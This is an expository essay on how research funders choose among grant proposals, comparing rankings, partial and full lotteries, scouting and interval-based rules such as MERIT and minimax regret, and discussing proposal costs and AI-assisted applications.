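An ordinary bandit rule settles on the first source, which is right for a funder who values every result, but a searcher who keeps only the best find should choose the second. Heavy tails don't determine whether a funder should value every result or only the best one. Even for the second source, the largest of 100 outcomes averages only about a fifth of the average total, so a funder who looked only at the best find would ignore most of the value.

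Carpentier and Valko's algorithm, ExtremeHunter, first tries each source many times to estimate its tail index and scale. From these estimates it calculates an optimistic figure for the largest value each source could produce over the whole period. It then repeatedly tries the source with the highest figure and updates the estimates. Carpentier and Valko prove that, as a fraction of the best possible value, the algorithm's shortfall shrinks toward zero as the number of trials grows. The proof assumes that the tails are close to a Pareto law and that the searcher knows a limit on how far they depart from it.

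*Max K-armed bandit* (2017) sharpened the earlier analysis and showed that the problem can be partly treated as an ordinary bandit problem. In the experiments in *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021), ExtremeHunter found large values but seldom picked the best source. Another rule, Max-Median, found values about as large and picked the best source most often. The paper concludes that the size of the best find is a poor measure of a rule when the number of trials is limited. The same problem applies to judging a funder by its one greatest success.

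Recent applications mostly involve outcomes with a ceiling. *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025) uses a rule called MaxUCB to choose among machine-learning methods when only the best resulting model matters, and *Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression* (2025) takes a similar approach to finding formulas that fit data. In such problems, the searcher looks for the option with the highest ceiling, and the first tries matter most. Under one of the distributions in the second paper, 100 tries of the best option bring the largest value to within about 10 percent of its ceiling on average. With a tail index of 1.5, there is no ceiling, and the largest value keeps growing, to about 4.6 times as much after 1,000 tries as after 100.

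### Avin's simulations of science funding

Shahar Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* applies the tension between exploration and exploitation to grant-making. It uses the kind of landscape that Sakamoto later adopted, a grid of possible projects in which neighbouring squares are similar and significant projects form hills. There is one researcher for every 200 squares. Each works on a project for two to seven years, adds its significance to the total, and then applies to move to the highest neighbouring square. Newcomers at random places compete for the same money, and about one application in five succeeds.

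The landscape changes in three ways. When a project finishes, the value of its square drops to zero. A major discovery lowers the value of the surrounding squares and creates a new hill at a random location elsewhere. The funder knows the value only of squares within two steps of a project that has already started, which is about a tenth of the grid at the beginning. Avin compared five ways of choosing whom to fund.

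| Strategy | Whom the funder supports |
|---|---|
| Best | Candidates on the highest squares, including squares nobody has seen |
| Best visible | Candidates on the highest squares the funder can see, which stands for peer review |
| Lottery | Candidates drawn at random from the whole pool |
| Old boys | The original researchers, with no newcomers |
| Triage | Half by best visible, half by a draw among candidates outside the funder's view |

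In an earlier draft, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, the lottery did slightly worse than best visible on a 50-by-50 grid because it ignored useful information about past successes. On a 500-by-500 grid, the lottery did far better than best visible. The number of researchers grew more slowly than the grid, so a new hill on the large grid usually appeared where the funder couldn't see it. The lottery could still fund a newcomer who happened to start there. Even on the small grid, best visible did worse than old boys. The draft suggests that best visible crowded researchers around the same promising projects, so one researcher's discovery reduced the value of the others' work.

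In the later version, the number of researchers grows in proportion to the grid. The choice of strategy mattered on grids of 100 by 100 or more, where the lottery and triage beat best visible. When finished projects were the only source of change, the all-seeing best strategy did better than the others, but with all three processes it did no better than the lottery or triage on large grids.

Avin also varied how far the funder could see on a 150-by-150 grid. The lottery beat best visible when the funder could see two or three steps, while triage kept its lead at four or five. To judge which distance is realistic, Avin used Boudreau and colleagues (2016), who found that reviewers' scores fall sharply when more than 70 percent of a proposal's key terms are new. If one step on the grid changes 30 to 50 percent of a project's content, reviewers would effectively reject anything three or more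 steps away.

### Does the lottery deserve the credit?

The tie between the lottery and the best strategy on large grids calls for caution, because Avin's best strategy funds the squares that are highest today and ignores how a discovery will lower the value of those around it. A funder with the same knowledge could spread researchers across the hills and do at least as well as the lottery. Best visible has the same weakness and never funds a project in order to see more of the grid. Avin notes that no strategy in the simulations deliberately favours variety and leaves this to future work.

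Triage comes closer to showing the value of exploration, because it reserves half of the awards for the unseen part of the grid. But the funder knows nothing about these candidates, so taking them in any order unrelated to their value would work as well as a draw. The simulations support reserving money for work that reviewers can't judge, and a draw is one simple way to allocate it.

Avin acknowledges that two dimensions are probably unrealistic. Real projects differ in many ways, and with more dimensions it is easier to get from one hill to another without crossing low ground. A two-dimensional grid therefore exaggerates how stuck existing researchers are, although newcomers reduce the problem. The researchers in the model also have equal ability, so the funder can't learn who is good, which is the main thing a real funder might learn over repeated rounds. The hills have a maximum height,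 so the lottery's success doesn't come from heavy tails. If a few hills were enormously higher than the rest, missing one would be a bigger loss.

The model's assumptions about turnover also favour the lottery. Researchers leave after a single failed application, and newcomers can start anywhere. Sakamoto considers both assumptions unrealistic, and dropping the second put baseline funding ahead of the lottery in the later model.

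In *Should we fund research randomly?*, Bedessem (2019) disputes the idea that reviewers can't judge distant projects, arguing that projects share techniques, instruments and goals with many others, so few are too isolated for anyone to judge their interest. Bedessem's example is the geneticists Beadle and Tatum, who studied the link between genes and enzymes in a bread mould in 1941. The vitamins they chose for their experiments also mattered to food companies, so people outside genetics had reasons to value the work. This argument shows that reviewers can often tell why a project would matter if it succeeded, but it gives less reason to think they can tell whether it will succeed, which a funder also needs to know.

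*A Mid-Level Approach to Modeling Scientific Communities* (Harnagel, 2018) made the landscape model more realistic by adding publication data and findings from peer-review studies. On a changing landscape, a pure lottery and a lottery among screened proposals did about as well as perfect selection. This makes it less likely that Avin's result depends on invented parameters, but lotteries performing as well as perfect selection raises the same doubt as before. Harnagel concludes that lotteries deserve pilot studies.

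### Lotteries and the quality of research

Over many rounds, funding also affects which researchers remain to apply. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) simulates 100 laboratories that compete for grants and test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory starts with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, meaning a 5 percent chance of reporting a positive result when a hypothesis is false. Old laboratories close, and new ones copy the methods of those with the most publications, with small random changes. Because journals in the basic version publish only positive results, laboratories with higher false-positive rates publish more, and their methods spread.

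About 36 percent of published findings are false at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and 92 percent would be false at a rate of 100 percent. Funding the most-published laboratories led to a runaway increase in false findings, and a pure lottery only delayed it. A lottery gives careful and careless laboratories the same chance of funding, so it can't counteract the advantage careless ones have in publishing.

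Funding the most careful laboratories kept false findings low, particularly when grants were small. Giving them only about a fifth of grants, and awarding the rest at random, also reduced false findings. A lottery that excluded only laboratories with false-positive rates above 30 percent often cut the share of false findings by 60 percent, compared with a pure lottery or funding by publications. These rules worked less well with very large grants, because an early win let a careless laboratory publish a great deal. With grants that large, the rules had to be combined with better peer review and more publication of negative results.

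The simulation assumes that the funder can measure a laboratory's false-positive rate, which Smaldino and colleagues admit is hard and may be expensive. They also point out that the most reliable research may be uninteresting. Their measure counts false findings but not the value of true ones, so it can't show whether a screened lottery would fund more breakthroughs.

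## The cost of producing a ranking

Any rule that beats a lottery needs scores, and producing them takes work. Applicants write proposals, reviewers read them and panels meet. If this work costs more than the value the ranking adds, a funder does better with a lottery, even when the ranking is correct.

Suppose A and B compete for one grant by writing proposals, and the stronger proposal wins. The grant would produce science worth 5 for A and 3 for B, and both know these figures. B will give up other work worth at most 3 to win, so A has to give up 3 to be sure of beating B, and the contest yields 5 − 3 = 2. A coin toss takes no work from either of them and yields 4 on average. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) makes this comparison for computer networks, where users may have to prove how much they want access by waiting or by doing pointless computation.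 With values v₁ ≥ v₂, the contest yields v₁ − v₂ and the coin toss (v₁ + v₂)/2, so the coin toss is better whenever v₁ is less than three times v₂. If A's project were worth 100 and B's 1, the contest would yield 99 and the coin toss 50.5.

### A contest for grants

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, extend this reasoning to a large pool of applicants. Each applicant has a project of scientific value v, which could be its expected number of discoveries, so v corresponds to expected impact. The applicant knows v but the funder doesn't. The applicant chooses the proposal's strength, x, and the funder gives grants to the share p of applicants with the strongest proposals, where p is called the payline.

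Writing costs g(v) × h(x), measured in the science the applicant could have done instead. A stronger proposal costs more, and a good idea is easier to write up than a poor one, so h rises with x and g falls with v. The applicant recoups a share k of this cost, because writing sharpens ideas. Winning may also bring private rewards v₀, such as promotion or prestige. The applicant picks the x that maximises

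(v₀ + v) × η(x) − (1 − k) × g(v) × h(x),

where η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins. That chance depends on how hard everyone else works, so Gross and Bergstrom look for the equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their own effort.

The solution is simple if reviewers judge proposals perfectly. Let v* be the threshold value, which a share p of the projects exceed. An applicant right at the threshold will spend up to the full value of winning. Anyone with a better project has to match that proposal's strength and has no reason to exceed it, and anyone with a worse project stays out. In Gross and Bergstrom's baseline, cost is inversely proportional to v, so an applicant with a project twice as good as the threshold project pays half as much to match it. With no private rewards, the loss for a project of value v is v*²/v, and

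science gained per award = average of (v − v*²/v) over projects above v*.

The net loss does not depend on k, the share of their effort that applicants recoup. Applicants who recoup a third of their effort put 50% more into writing than those who recoup nothing, so their net loss is the same.

In the baseline, project values run from 0.25 to 1 with a triangular distribution in which lower values are more common. The share of projects with values above v is (16/9) × (1 − v)². Putting this share into the formula gives the following results.

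| Payline | Threshold v* | Average value of a funded project | Science lost to writing, per award | Science gained per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

A tougher contest picks better projects but wastes more, and here the waste grows faster than the gain in quality. The last row is plausible, since success rates for some calls in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, fell as low as 2 percent in 2025, according to Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools*.

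### Why the payline drops out of a lottery

Suppose the funder holds a partial lottery with a lottery line q of 45 percent and a payline of 15 percent. Of 1,000 applicants, 450 qualify for the draw and 150 win. Each qualifier has a one-in-three chance of a grant, so a place in the draw is worth a third as much as a grant, and each qualifier puts in a third of the effort they would in a contest that funds all 450. There are three qualifiers for every award, so the effort per award is the same in both. The winners' average value is also the same, because the draw gives every qualifier an equal chance.

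Gross and Bergstrom's main result is that a partial lottery with qualifying line q gains as much science per award as a contest with payline q, however few of the qualifiers win. They also prove this for imperfect reviewers. The efficiency of a lottery with several tiers, in which proposals in higher tiers have better odds, doesn't depend on the payline either. In their numerical example, it lies between the efficiencies of the contest and the simple lottery.

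In the baseline, 150 awards therefore produce a gain of about 42 units of science by lottery and 27 by contest. The lottery's winners are weaker, with an average value of 0.66 instead of 0.81, but applicants waste much less time. Applicants with projects worth more than about 0.79 still do better in the contest. They are the top 7.5 percent of the pool and half of those who would win the contest.

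The baseline also supports a full lottery with no proposals. If the funder draws among all 1,000 applicants, they spend no time on proposals and each award yields the average project value, 0.50, compared with 0.28. However, the model holds the applicant pool fixed. A lottery without proposals would attract people with no serious project, and a funder would need some way to keep them out.

### Pareto values reverse the result

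The baseline's best project is worth only four times its worst. Gross and Bergstrom don't try a heavy-tailed distribution, but their formula covers one, and the figures that follow are a calculation from that formula, not results they report. Suppose project values follow a Pareto law with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5. Projects above v* are worth 3v* on average, and the average of 1/v among them is 0.6/v*. The science lost to writing is then v*² × 0.6/v*, or 0.6v*, and

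science gained per award = 3v* − 0.6v* = 2.4v*.

At payline p, the threshold is p^(−1/1.5), or 3.54 at 15 percent and 1.70 at 45 percent. Writing proposals uses up a fifth of the value of the funded science at any payline, leaving a gain per award of 8.5 for the contest and 4.1 for the lottery with a 45 percent line. A tougher contest therefore always increases the gain per award.

For any tail index a above 1, the gain per award is 2a/(a² − 1) × v*, and the share lost to writing is (a − 1)/(a + 1). A contest always yields a larger gain per award than a lottery whose line admits more applicants than the contest funds. It beats a free draw only when the payline is below (2/(a + 1))^a, which is 72 percent at a tail index of 1.5 and 12.5 percent at an index of 3.

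Gross and Bergstrom prove that with perfect reviewers, the gain per award eventually shrinks towards zero as the payline falls, because the last few contestants are all close to the maximum project value. The proof assumes that such a maximum exists, but a Pareto distribution has none. Capping values at 1,000 times the minimum changes the two figures to about 7.9 and 3.9, and the gain per award then starts to shrink at a payline of about one in 12,000.

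Hartline and Roughgarden give the general rule for contests in which effort costs everyone the same. What the winners have left after paying for their effort equals, on average, the ratio

(share of applicants above v)/(density of applicants at v),

averaged over the winners. If this ratio falls as v rises, picking high-value applicants reduces what is left, and a plain lottery is the best rule. If it rises, a full ranking is best. For the triangular distribution the ratio is (1 − v)/2, which falls. For a Pareto law it is v/a, which rises. For an exponential distribution, which lies between the two, it is constant, so a lottery and a ranking tie.

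### What applicants know about their own projects

The v in these formulas is the expected impact that applicants know before they write, not the outcome, so heavy-tailed outcomes do not by themselves imply that contests are better.

In the earlier example, nearly all the skew comes from luck, and expected impacts run only from 3.00 to 3.21. Suppose a large pool of projects is spread evenly over that range. At a 15 percent payline, the funded projects are worth 3.19 each on average, and applicants lose 3.16 per award competing for them.

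| What applicants know | Free draw, no proposals | Lottery with a 45% line | Contest with a 15% payline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value between 0.25 and 1 (triangular) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Pareto value, tail index 3 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| Pareto value, tail index 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Quality within 7 percent, then Pareto luck | 3.1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The last two rows have practically the same distribution of outcomes, but the contest is nearly three times as good as a free draw in one and wastes 99 percent of the value it selects in the other. The case for using a lottery to avoid this waste therefore depends on a narrow spread in the expected impacts that applicants know, not on the spread of outcomes by itself.

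Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, derive a similar condition from a model in which workers exert effort to show their ability and employers then decide how much to invest in each. Treating every worker as average instead wastes no effort but misdirects the investment. In one version of the model, letting workers compete is better only if the standard deviation of ability exceeds its mean. A heavy-tailed distribution can easily meet this condition, unlike a bell curve of positive abilities, which rarely comes close.

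Reviewers may also know something about impact that applicants don't, perhaps because they have seen similar projects fail. Selecting on that knowledge adds value without causing extra effort, because applicants can't compete on something that looks like luck to them.

There is little direct evidence on what applicants know. Bertolotti and colleagues found wide gaps in self-rated productivity among American professors, which would favour a contest, but they asked about people, not projects.

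### Imperfect reviewers and private rewards

Real panels make mistakes. Gross and Bergstrom model reviewers who easily recognise weak proposals but have trouble ranking strong ones, and again find that efficiency falls as the payline drops. Mistakes help a little at very low paylines, because strong applicants have less reason to polish a proposal when polishing it barely changes the odds of winning. Even a contest for a single award then produces some gain for science.

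If a panel's choice among the top 45 percent is no better than chance, and applicants know it, a contest with a 15 percent payline is already equivalent to the partial lottery, with the same effort and the same gain. Announcing a draw would then save no effort. It would save effort if applicants had been overestimating the panel's ability to choose, because, as Gross and Bergstrom point out, people who don't realise how random a contest is put too much work into it.

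Private rewards make contests worse because they raise what applicants will spend without changing which projects win. The loss for a project of value v becomes (v₀ + v*) × v*/v. With a private reward v₀ of 0.25, a quarter of the best project's value, the baseline contest at a 15 percent payline loses 0.04 per award, so science would be better off if the funder had cancelled the competition and shared out the money. The lottery with a 45 percent line still gains 0.09.

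The contest withstands private rewards much better when project values are heavy-tailed. At a tail index of 1.5, private rewards reduce the contest's net benefit by a further 0.6 × v₀ per award at any payline, so the contest does worse than a free draw only if v₀ exceeds about 9, three times the value of the average project. But private rewards are probably large for many academics, whose promotion may depend on grants. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that funders pay universities' overheads separately from awards, so that administrators have less reason to push staff into applying. They also hope that an openly random system would make universities stop treating grants as proof of merit.

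### What applications cost

Many researchers have measured the time that goes into proposals. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews the economic and other costs of competitive funding. One survey cited by Gross and Bergstrom found that faculty at top American universities spent 8 percent of their working time, and 19 percent of the time available for research, on proposals. Schweiger's *Can't We Do Better?* found that a new proposal in Austrian energy research took about 50 working days. At the success rate of the time, applicants spent about 300 person-days for each winning proposal.

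The most detailed figures come from *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, a survey of applicants, reviewers and panel members in four schemes run by two British research councils. The survey ran from April 2022 to June 2023 and had a response rate of only 11 percent. The median lead applicant spent 25 days on an application, and the median co-applicant spent 6 days.

| Who bears the cost | Cost per application | Share |
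|---|---|---|
| Applicants | £21,741 | 89% |
| Reviewers | £1,793 | 7% |
| Panel members | £911 | 4% |
| Total | £24,445 | 100% |

The average application asked for £849,000, and 23 percent succeeded. Including the time spent on failed applications, each award took about £106,000 worth of people's time, or 13 percent of the money awarded.

At a 23 percent payline, the contest model predicts that applicants would lose 72 percent of the value of the funded science in the triangular baseline and 20 percent in the Pareto version with a tail index of 1.5. The measured 13 percent is much closer to the second figure. This is only weak evidence that applicants' projects differ widely in expected impact, since salary costs aren't the same as lost science and an applicant may value a grant at much less than its full amount. The measurement does suggest that the baseline's highest figures are too high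 for grants of this size.

The model also fits the finding that winners had spent fewer days on their applications than losers, after adjustment for experience, grant size and other factors. One would expect this if good projects are easier to write up.

Gross and Bergstrom do not count reviewers' time, and counting it slightly favours the contest. With perfect reviewers, weak applicants stay out of a contest, so there is one proposal to review per award, compared with three in a lottery with a 45 percent line and a 15 percent payline. In the triangular baseline, the extra reviewing cancels the lottery's advantage if one review costs more than about 8 percent of the value of a funded project. In the British schemes, reviewers and panels together cost 0.3 percent of the amount requested. To save much money, a funder therefore has to get applicants to write less. Replacing the panel's final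 ranking with a draw saves only part of the 4 percent that panels cost. Drawing lots before applicants write full proposals can save far more, as a German funding line that tried it reported.

### Shorter forms

In the model, shortening the application doesn't reduce waste. The threshold applicant puts in as much effort as winning is worth, so everyone works harder on an easier form. Frankel and Kartik prove this for a broad class of signalling contests. The share of the prize that contestants waste doesn't depend on how hard the test is or how much is at stake. It rises with the number of competitors and falls with the number of prizes.

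Two reforms turned out much as the theory predicts. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its project grant applications, and researchers then spent more time applying. In 2012 two divisions of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) replaced two competitions a year with one two-stage competition, partly to reduce the workload. Applicants' total workload hardly changed, and the NSF later dropped the scheme. In a 2026 review, the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) found mixed success for shorter forms, two-stage processes and greater freedom for programme managers. It also noted that most studies cover a single scheme in one country.

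### Machine-written proposals

Language models reduce the effort of writing for everyone, which by itself has the same effect as shortening the application form. But they may also remove the advantage of having a good idea, by making weak projects as easy to write up as strong ones. In that case, each winner in the contest model loses v* instead of v*²/v. At a 15 percent payline, the gain per award falls from 0.18 to 0.10 in the baseline, and from 8.5 to 7.1 with Pareto values. The ranking remains informative in both cases because applicants with better projects still want the grant more. If all applicants wanted it equally, for the prestige, their effort would not indicate the quality of their projects.

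*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) adds a case in which better tools for both strong and weak candidates lower total welfare even though the signals still reveal ability perfectly. Evidence from a freelance job platform suggests a worse outcome, in which the signal stops working. According to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), before language models, better written proposals predicted more effort by the worker, and effort predicted whether a hired worker completed the job. After language models arrived, employers' choices depended much less on the proposals. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, better ones were associated with less effort.

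Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, examined every proposal that two large American universities submitted to the NSF and the NIH from 2021 to 2025. They estimated language model use from the wording of the abstracts and compared proposals by the same researcher. Proposals with high use had about a 4 percentage point higher chance of NIH funding than those with low use, but there was no detectable difference at the NSF. Funded NIH projects with high use produced about 5 percent more papers early on, but no significant increase in highly cited ones. Proposals with higher use were also more similar to what each agency had recently funded. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the tools improving the proposal more than the project.

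Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon gathered data from 12 research funders and found that applications were on average 57 percent higher in 2025 than in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the EU's Marie Curie fellowships were up 142 percent. Rees and Wilsdon say they can't yet tell how much of the increase is due to AI. Early data for 2026 suggest that growth is speeding up, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

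It is unknown whether applicants now spend less effort in total, because these studies count applications, not hours, and the British survey ended in mid-2023. If the number of awards stays the same and applications rise by 57 percent, applicants' effort per award falls only if each application takes more than 36 percent less work. For Marie Curie fellowships, the required reduction is 59 percent. Unless reviewers read faster, their work per award rises in proportion to the number of applications.

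Better-written proposals also weaken the quality threshold that partial lotteries rely on. Only about 5 percent of applications now fall below it, compared with about 20 percent in 2018. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, argue that fine ranking no longer makes sense when nearly every proposal looks excellent, and recommend lotteries. But when 95 percent of applicants qualify, a partial lottery is close to a uniform one. In the Pareto example it gains 2.5 per award, against 8.5 for a contest in which reviewers can still tell projects apart. Bulla and Mikula's advice is right if reviewers can no longer detect differences between projects by any means, but signals other than proposals may still work.

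Funders are trying several of them. The NIH has said since July 2025 that it won't treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own work, a rule that Rees and Wilsdon consider unenforceable. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, began a package of eight measures in October 2026, including interviews for higher-risk awards, a trial of letting staff reject applications before review, and wider use of review by fellow applicants.

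### Past work and scouting

A funder can also judge applicants by research they have already finished. Gross and Bergstrom favour this because researchers would then compete by doing science instead of describing it. In their model, however, this isn't enough by itself, because applicants who benefit from the extra work do more of it, which cancels out the gain. Any net gain has to come from benefits that applicants ignore, such as other scientists using their published results. Rees and Wilsdon likewise want funders to look at the researcher, the team and its past and current work, with AI tools helping to compare records.

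An applicant's track record is quick to read and hard to fake on short notice. Gross and Bergstrom list three drawbacks of relying on it: advantages compound, previously excluded groups face barriers, and the measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it (Goodhart's law). Smaldino and colleagues show how serious the last problem can get with a simulation in which funding the most-published laboratories spread careless methods. A track record is also better evidence about a person than about a project, so it is more useful for awarding long-term support than for judging a single unusual idea.

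The other alternative is scouting, in which a programme officer looks for promising projects without taking applications. Suppose a scout examines seven projects at random for each award and funds the best. With Pareto values and a tail index of 1.5, the best project is worth about 10 on average, while the contest gains 8.5 at a 15 percent payline. Scouting is better if the scout can judge all seven projects correctly for less than 1.5, or about 0.2 each. In the triangular baseline, the best of seven is worth 0.76 and a free draw yields 0.50, so scouting beats the draw only if the scout spends less than 0.04 per project.

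However, scouts seldom choose researchers at random. They tend to find people they already know or people at famous institutions, and researchers who learn who the scouts are can court them instead of writing proposals. If a scout's attention is worth as much as a grant, researchers will compete just as hard for it.

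## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Every rule so far starts from a single number for each candidate. Suppose instead that the funder knows only that proposal A is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 and proposal B between 3.5 and 5.9, and nobody can say how likely any value inside those ranges is. The same ranges appeared earlier with estimates of 4.9 for A and 4.7 for B, which made A the choice. Without those estimates, either proposal could be better, so a funder who picks A may be wrong, as may one who picks B. A coin toss has a one-half chance of picking the better proposal, whichever one it is.

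Economists use the term ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, for situations where the chooser can list what might be true but can't attach probabilities to the list. The averaging proof still holds for each possibility separately, since the toss never beats the choice that is best under that possibility. But the best choice depends on which possibility is true, and the funder has to choose before knowing that.

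Drawing lots can help more when there are more candidates. If 100 proposals with overlapping ranges compete for 10 grants, a uniform lottery funds one of the true top ten on average, whichever proposals those are. A fixed choice of ten guarantees none, because the true top ten might all be among the other 90.

### MERIT

Goldberg and colleagues designed MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k) for a funder in this position. The funder supplies a lower and an upper limit for each proposal. These could be the lowest and highest scores that reviewers gave, or the average scores the proposal would have if every missing review gave it the lowest or the highest possible score. They could also come from several scoring models that the funder finds equally plausible.

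MERIT uses the limits only to compare pairs of proposals. If one proposal's lower limit is above another's upper limit, MERIT treats the first as better. Otherwise, either could be better. Any ranking consistent with these comparisons could be the true one, so MERIT chooses the selection probabilities that maximise the expected number of true top-k proposals selected under the least favourable of those rankings.

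Suppose six proposals, A to F, compete for two grants, and their ranges are 6–9, 3–8, 3–7, 2–7, 2–5 and 1–4. A is clearly better than E and F, but the ranges of every other pair overlap. The last column of the table shows how many of the true top two each rule funds on average in its worst case. The ranking and the Swiss procedure use the midpoints of the ranges as estimates.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F | Worst case |
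|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k ranking | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform lottery | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Swiss procedure | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| MERIT | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The ranking guarantees nothing because C and D might be the best two. Under MERIT's probabilities, the worst-case total is 0.8, which occurs when the best two are both among B, C and D (0.4 + 0.4) or are A and either E or F (0.8 + 0). Raising A's chance would lower the first total, and cutting it would lower the second.

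Another fault of the uniform lottery is that it can fund E and reject A. MERIT never funds a proposal while rejecting a clearly better one, a condition Goldberg and colleagues call ex post validity. The common practice of drawing among all proposals above a quality threshold can violate this condition, because two qualifying proposals may have ranges that don't overlap.

Finding the probabilities is hard in principle, since the number of possible top-k groups explodes as the pool grows. The algorithm avoids listing them all:

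1. It finds the best probabilities against a short list of possible top-k groups, and notes the worst case they seem to guarantee.
2. It searches for the group that those probabilities serve worst. This takes only k + 1 checks, after sorting the proposals by their lower limits. In the example, one check assumes that A isn't in the top two, so both members must overlap A, and it takes the two with the lowest chances among B, C and D. Another assumes that A is in and B is out, and the last assumes that both are in.
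3. If some group does worse than the noted guarantee, the algorithm adds it to the list and starts again. If none does, the probabilities are optimal.
4. It moves probability from any proposal to a clearly better one until the better one is certain to win or the worse one has no chance. It then draws the winners by the method of laid-out segments described earlier.

On real review data the search needed fewer than 30 rounds, and a laptop handled more than 11,000 papers in under five minutes.

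### How MERIT compares

In Goldberg and colleagues' simulation of the Swiss foundation's model, MERIT did about as well as the Swiss lottery and the ranking by adjusted scores. In the worst case, on ranges built from real reviews at the Swiss foundation, NeurIPS and ICLR, MERIT did better than both alternatives on every dataset. Its guaranteed share of the top k exceeded the Swiss procedure's by up to 19 percentage points. When 40 percent of the Swiss reviews were missing and the ranges allowed for any mark the absent reviewers might have given, a ranking guaranteed almost none of the top k.

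MERIT was bound to win the worst-case comparison because it maximises the quantity being compared, so only the size of the gap is informative. A more telling test used probabilities that really were wrong, which is the situation MERIT is meant for. Simulated reviewers stretched or squeezed the marking scale by different amounts, and the model behind the ranges ignored this. All the rules did worse as the distortion grew, and MERIT did no better or worse than a ranking by the faulty model's scores.

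MERIT's results also depend heavily on where the ranges come from. Using the same reviews of the Swiss proposals, it accepts 28.3 percent outright and draws lots among another 3.4 percent when the ranges come from the Swiss model, but accepts 5.4 percent and draws lots among 26.9 percent when the ranges allow for missing marks. A funder who distrusts probabilities therefore still has to trust the limits of the ranges. MERIT also treats ranges that barely touch the same as ranges that coincide.

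It can also lower a proposal's chance of funding when the budget grows. Suppose that, of four proposals, the first is clearly better than the third and fourth, and no other comparison is clear. With one grant, only the first two could be the best, so the second has a one in two chance. With two grants, the first is certainly in the top two and any of the others could join it, so the second proposal's chance drops to one in three. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule can always have the best worst case and also avoid this.

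For heavy-tailed outcomes, MERIT's main weakness is that it counts proposals, giving the same credit for finding the tenth-best as for finding the best, even if the best is worth a hundred times more. Goldberg and colleagues leave other ways of valuing the winners as an open problem.

### Minimax regret and large upsides

Suppose a funder can award one grant, to A or B. A surely yields 1, and B yields either 0 or M. The funder has no idea how likely B is to succeed. Because the ranges overlap, MERIT tosses a coin, whether M is 4 or 100.

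Two older criteria use the payoffs themselves. Maximin picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. That is always A, since B might yield nothing. Minimax regret picks the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. (When the payoff is a count of top-k winners, as in MERIT, the two criteria agree, because perfect selection always scores k.)

Let q be the probability of funding B. If B would yield 0, the best choice is A, and the funder loses q on average. If B would yield M, the best choice is B, and the funder loses (1 − q) × (M − 1). Raising q increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

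q = (M − 1)/M.

| Rule | Chance for B (M = 4) | Largest regret | Chance for B (M = 100) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 3 | 0 | 99 |
| MERIT | 50% | 1.5 | 50% | 49.5 |
| Minimax regret | 75% | 0.75 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Always fund B | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

A large possible upside pushes a funder who uses minimax regret towards the long shot, while maximin ignores the upside. A larger upside also reduces the benefit of drawing lots. When M is 4, drawing lots instead of funding B cuts the largest regret by a quarter, but when M is 100 the reduction is only 1 percent. Minimax regret therefore gives a funder who fears missing a huge success a strong argument for backing long shots, but only a weak one for drawing lots.

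When both options are uncertain, the rule needs a lower limit L and an upper limit U for each. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general form:

chance for B = (U_B − L_A)/[(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

The most the funder can lose by wrongly choosing A is U_B − L_A, and the most it can lose by wrongly choosing B is U_A − L_B. If both proposals might yield nothing, each one's chance of being chosen is proportional to its upper limit. A proposal with an upper limit of 900 then has a 90% chance against one with an upper limit of 100. Applicants could improve their chances by persuading the funder to raise their upper limits, so funders would need to get these limits from another source.

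Heavy tails make the limits hard to set because past results don't show how large a success could be. If both long shots have unbounded payoffs, every rule has unlimited regret and the criterion can't rank them. Expected impact had the same problem when means were infinite.

### Ranges that data cannot narrow

Most of the work on minimax regret concerns the choice of a medical treatment or a public policy. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) considers a planner who knows how well an existing policy works but knows only the range in which a new one's effectiveness must lie. It applies the minimax-regret formula to a school district whose pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades of high school. A new preparatory programme could lead to an average anywhere from 0 to 4, so the planner should put (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5 percent, of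 pupils into it. After a year, 90 percent of the pupils in the programme have completed the first grade. Their average must therefore lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and the recommended share rises to 40 percent. As more results come in, it rises to 50, 70 and finally 100 percent. Each year's share is the one the criterion recommends for that year alone, so the planner learns from each group of pupils without sacrificing its interests for the next.

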